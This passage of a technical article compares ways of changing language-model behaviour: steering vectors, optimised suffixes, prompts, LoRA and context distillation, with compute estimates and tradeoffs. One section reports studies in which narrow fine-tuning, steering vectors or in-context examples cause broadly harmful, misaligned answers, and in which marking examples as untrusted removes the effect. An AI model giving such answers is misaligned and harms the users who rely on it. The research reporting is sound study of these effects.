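*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that steers the model's attention queries. On TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA improved the target behaviour less than steering did, and the fine-tuned model's general ability kept falling as the number of training examples grew. The paper presents this as a case study with small datasets, not as an exhaustive comparison. AxBench, in contrast, ranked LoRA above every steering vector it tested. The results depend on the task and the settings, so neither approach is clearly better at changing behaviour.

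Results from image generators are clearer. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning improved a frozen image model more than ordinary reinforcement learning on the weights did. But when the model had to draw fictional people it had never seen, steering vectors gave only 68% to 83% of LoRA fine-tuning's improvement in likeness. LoRA also did better than the vectors when it was limited to the same number of parameters. This fits the idea that steering is better at drawing out existing abilities than at adding new content, although image models may differ from language models here.

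### A break-even calculation

Steering has a reputation for being cheap, but a discrete token search can take far more compute than a small fine-tune. A rough comparison can use *token passes*, where one token going forward through the model counts as one pass. A token in training counts as three, because the backward calculation takes about twice as much work as the forward one. (This overstates the cost of LoRA, which doesn't need gradients for the original weights.)

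Assume that a passage has 200 tokens, and that the suffix, question and target answer add 50. The LoRA run uses 1,000 examples of 250 tokens each and goes through them three times:

$$1{,}000 \times 250 \times 3 \times 3 = 2.25 \text{ million token passes}$$

With the search settings of Dinh Ho and colleagues, finding a suffix for one passage takes 51,200 evaluations, and finding a universal suffix takes 2.56 million. Each evaluation processes all 250 tokens, or only the last 50 if the program keeps the passage in the key-value cache.

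| Job | Without cache reuse | With cache reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix for one passage | 12.8 million | 2.6 million |
| Universal suffix | 640 million | 128 million |
| GrAInS vector from 50 examples | 0.4 million | – |
| LoRA on 1,000 examples | 2.25 million | – |

(The gradient calculations in the searches would add at most 6%, and the table leaves them out.)

Even with cache reuse, finding a suffix for one question about one passage takes slightly more compute than the LoRA run. Finding a universal suffix takes as much compute as 57 LoRA runs with reuse and 284 without. Reuse saves more compute on longer documents. With a 2,000-token passage, a single-passage search takes 105 million token passes without reuse but still 2.6 million with it.

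However, the search needs much less data. The universal search used 20 passages, while the LoRA run needs 1,000 prompts with good answers. At two minutes per example, writing them would take about 33 hours, which could easily cost more than the compute.

A suffix also adds compute to every query. A 250-token query with a 100-token answer takes 350 token passes, and a 20-token suffix adds about 6% to that, while a merged LoRA update adds nothing. A universal suffix therefore takes more compute than LoRA however many queries are run, because it takes more to find and more to use.

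A written instruction takes no compute to find. If it has 20 tokens, the LoRA run saves compute only after 112,500 queries. With a 1,000-token prompt, that falls to 2,250 queries. If the instruction comes before everything that varies between users, a server can process it once and reuse the stored keys and values, which leaves little compute for fine-tuning to save. A suffix placed after each user's own text can't be cached this way, although one attached to a popular document can.

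Compute adds up much faster when every query needs a new search. SelfControl takes about nine times as long as ordinary answering. If compute rises in proportion, each query needs roughly 2,950 extra token passes, and after about 760 queries the extra compute equals that of the LoRA run. A fixed steering vector adds much less time, with Nguyen and colleagues measuring a slowdown of under 4%.

These estimates cover only arithmetic, not time or money. A GPU processes a long prompt much faster than it generates the same number of tokens one by one. A developer may have to repeat a LoRA run several times to find good settings, but ten runs would still use less than a fifth of the compute for the universal search with cache reuse.

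### Forgetting, and side effects without training

The usual safety argument for freezing a model is that its weights hold everything it has learned, so changing them for one purpose can damage something else. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning covers only the new examples, so it doesn't protect abilities that those examples don't use. The drop of 1.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU after LoRA training is a mild case. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing general examples into the training data or by penalising changes from the original model, as DPO does through $p_{\text{ref}}$.

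A steered model can lose abilities while the steering is on, even though its weights don't change. In the GrAInS comparison, CAA lowered Llama's MMLU score by nearly 18 points, more than ten times the drop from LoRA. Removing the vector restores the lost abilities, but until then users may get wrong answers.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric, so strengthening behaviour A could strengthen B while strengthening B weakened A. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the link between their behaviours, so comparing vectors doesn't reliably predict side effects. The paper therefore trains a separate method to predict which behaviours will change and in which direction.

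A steering method can leave the weights unchanged and still have side effects. GrAInS and CAA both leave the weights unchanged, but their effects on general ability were very different.

### When narrow training spreads

A more worrying side effect of fine-tuning is *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. A general knowledge test such as MMLU could easily fail to detect this.

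The side effects of narrow fine-tuning spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), the original model's activations on the test questions helped predict how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning, so the outcome depends partly on how the model represented those questions beforehand. The researchers also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case of a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

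Freezing the weights doesn't rule out this kind of spread. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steering vector derived from a narrow task also causes broad misalignment, and that the harmful answers were more coherent than those of fine-tuned models. The severity varied a lot between models. Building the vector involved some fine-tuning, so the method mixes the two approaches, but the finished vector works by changing activations.

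Text in the prompt can have a similar effect on some models. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of reckless advice about money or sport, then asked it 64 general questions. The rate of misaligned answers was below 1% when the advice appeared in documents to consult, and 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as answers an assistant had given. Some of the questions touched on money or physical risk, so Liu and colleagues also looked at 35 questions that did not. On those, the financial examples led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when presented as an assistant's answers and 1.1% of the time when presented as documents.

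Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Smaller open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. In a separate test on Gemini, a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence eliminated the effect. The spread therefore depends on the model and on how the prompt presents the examples, and a developer can sometimes prevent it by adding text to the prompt.

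Optimised suffixes haven't had a comparable test. Dinh Ho and colleagues did not check whether the suffix changes the model's answers on unrelated subjects, so anyone who wants to use a suffix on safety grounds would have to test that first.

### Easy to remove, easy to leave out

One clear safety advantage of keeping the model frozen is that removing the suffix or vector restores the original model exactly. If a problem appears, the operator can turn off the steering without retraining.

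LoRA can also be reversible. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a review of adaptation methods, rates it as fully reversible. A developer who has kept the original weights can reload them even after merging the LoRA update or running a full fine-tune. Fine-tuning is irreversible only if nobody kept a copy of the original weights, or if other people have already downloaded the new model.

The drawback of steering is that the steering text must be in the prompt every time. If a user copies a document without its suffix, the model goes back to its old behaviour. A long conversation can push an instruction out of the context window. The effect can also fade while the suffix is still in the prompt, as happened with Llama when the user repeated the question.

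Vectors have the same problem within a single answer. Brief steering is enough for some behaviours, but it was not enough on TruthfulQA when Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen. Its accuracy was 51.4% without their vector, 53.9% when they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, and 59.9% when they added it at every token.

The steering effect ends with the prompt, which is convenient for a temporary style, such as formal German for one customer. It's a problem if the aim is to stop a model from revealing email addresses, because one request without the steering could leak an address. Fine-tuning covers every request to that copy of the model, although it doesn't guarantee that every answer will be right. The developer also has to redo it when moving to a new base model.

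### Training the prompt into the weights

*Context distillation* makes the effect of a prompt lasting. The developer starts with a prompt that works, then trains the model without the prompt (the student) to behave like the model with it (the teacher).

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on its own answers:

1. Give the student a question $x$ without the prompt $c$, and let it write an answer $y$.
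2. Run the teacher on the same answer with $c$ in view, and record its probabilities for every next token.
3. Change the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The loss for one answer is the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c, x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Answer in German" and the user types "Good morning". The teacher gives "Guten" a probability of 0.90 and "Good" 0.10, while the student gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence at the first token is

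$$0.02\,\log\frac{0.02}{0.90} + 0.98\,\log\frac{0.98}{0.10} \approx 2.16$$

It falls to zero if the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Training on the student's own text lets the teacher correct mistakes the student makes, which might never appear in examples written by the teacher.

Cartridges are trained on a similar objective, but the result is a removable cache instead of a change to the weights. DPO on SelfControl's outputs is less closely related, though it also uses a temporary intervention to produce a permanent one. An optimised suffix could also take the place of $c$, and the trained model would then no longer need the suffix.

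After this training, queries need no extra tokens, and nobody can forget to include the prompt. For example, a developer might use a 1,000-token prompt and 1,000 training questions of 50 tokens, each with a 100-token answer. For each question, the student generates its answer (150 token passes) and trains on it (450), and the teacher reads the prompt, question and answer (1,150). The total is 1.75 million token passes, which equals the processing saved over 1,750 queries if the server would otherwise process the prompt every time.

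In return, the developer gives up the main advantages of a prompt. A reviewer can no longer read the instruction in the model's input, and an operator can't delete it for one customer. If the prompt contained a price list, updating the prices requires more training. Distillation also brings back the risks of forgetting and of the trained behavior appearing where it isn't wanted, and it can copy the prompt's side effects into the weights.

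It can also be unclear how a model will behave if it is later given a prompt that has already been distilled into its weights. *When Context Returns* (2026) studies how to make distillation robust to this. The system prompts distilled in its experiments had first been optimised by an automatic search, so searching for a prompt and changing the weights can be two stages of one process.

### The methods side by side

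The costs below use the assumptions of the break-even calculation, with "M" for a million token passes.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Persistence | Reversal | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Text input | Writing time, plus its tokens in each query | While it is in the prompt | Delete it | Works on many models, with uneven success |
| Optimised suffix | Gradients to find it, text input to use it | 2.6M to 640M, plus about 20 tokens per query | While it is in the prompt, and may fade in later messages | Delete it | Often works on new prompts if universal; unpredictable on other models |
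| Trained prefix | Gradients to train it, vector input to use it | Similar to LoRA for a small task, much more for a Cartridge | While loaded | Unload it | New inputs on the same model |
| SelfControl search | Gradients and cache for every query | About nine times the normal running time | One answer | Stop the search | Needs a new search for each input |
| GrAInS vector | Gradients to build it, activations to use it | 0.4M, plus a slowdown of under 4% | While the server adds it | Stop adding it | Worked on a second dataset; needs rebuilding for other models |
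| LoRA | Weights and gradients to train it, text input to use it | 2.25M and 1,000 examples, then nothing extra once merged | Every query to that model | Remove it, or reload the original weights | Needs retraining for other models |
| Context distillation | Weights and gradients to train it, text input to use it | 1.75M for a 1,000-token prompt, then nothing extra | Every query to that model | Reload the original weights | The prompt can be reused to train another model |
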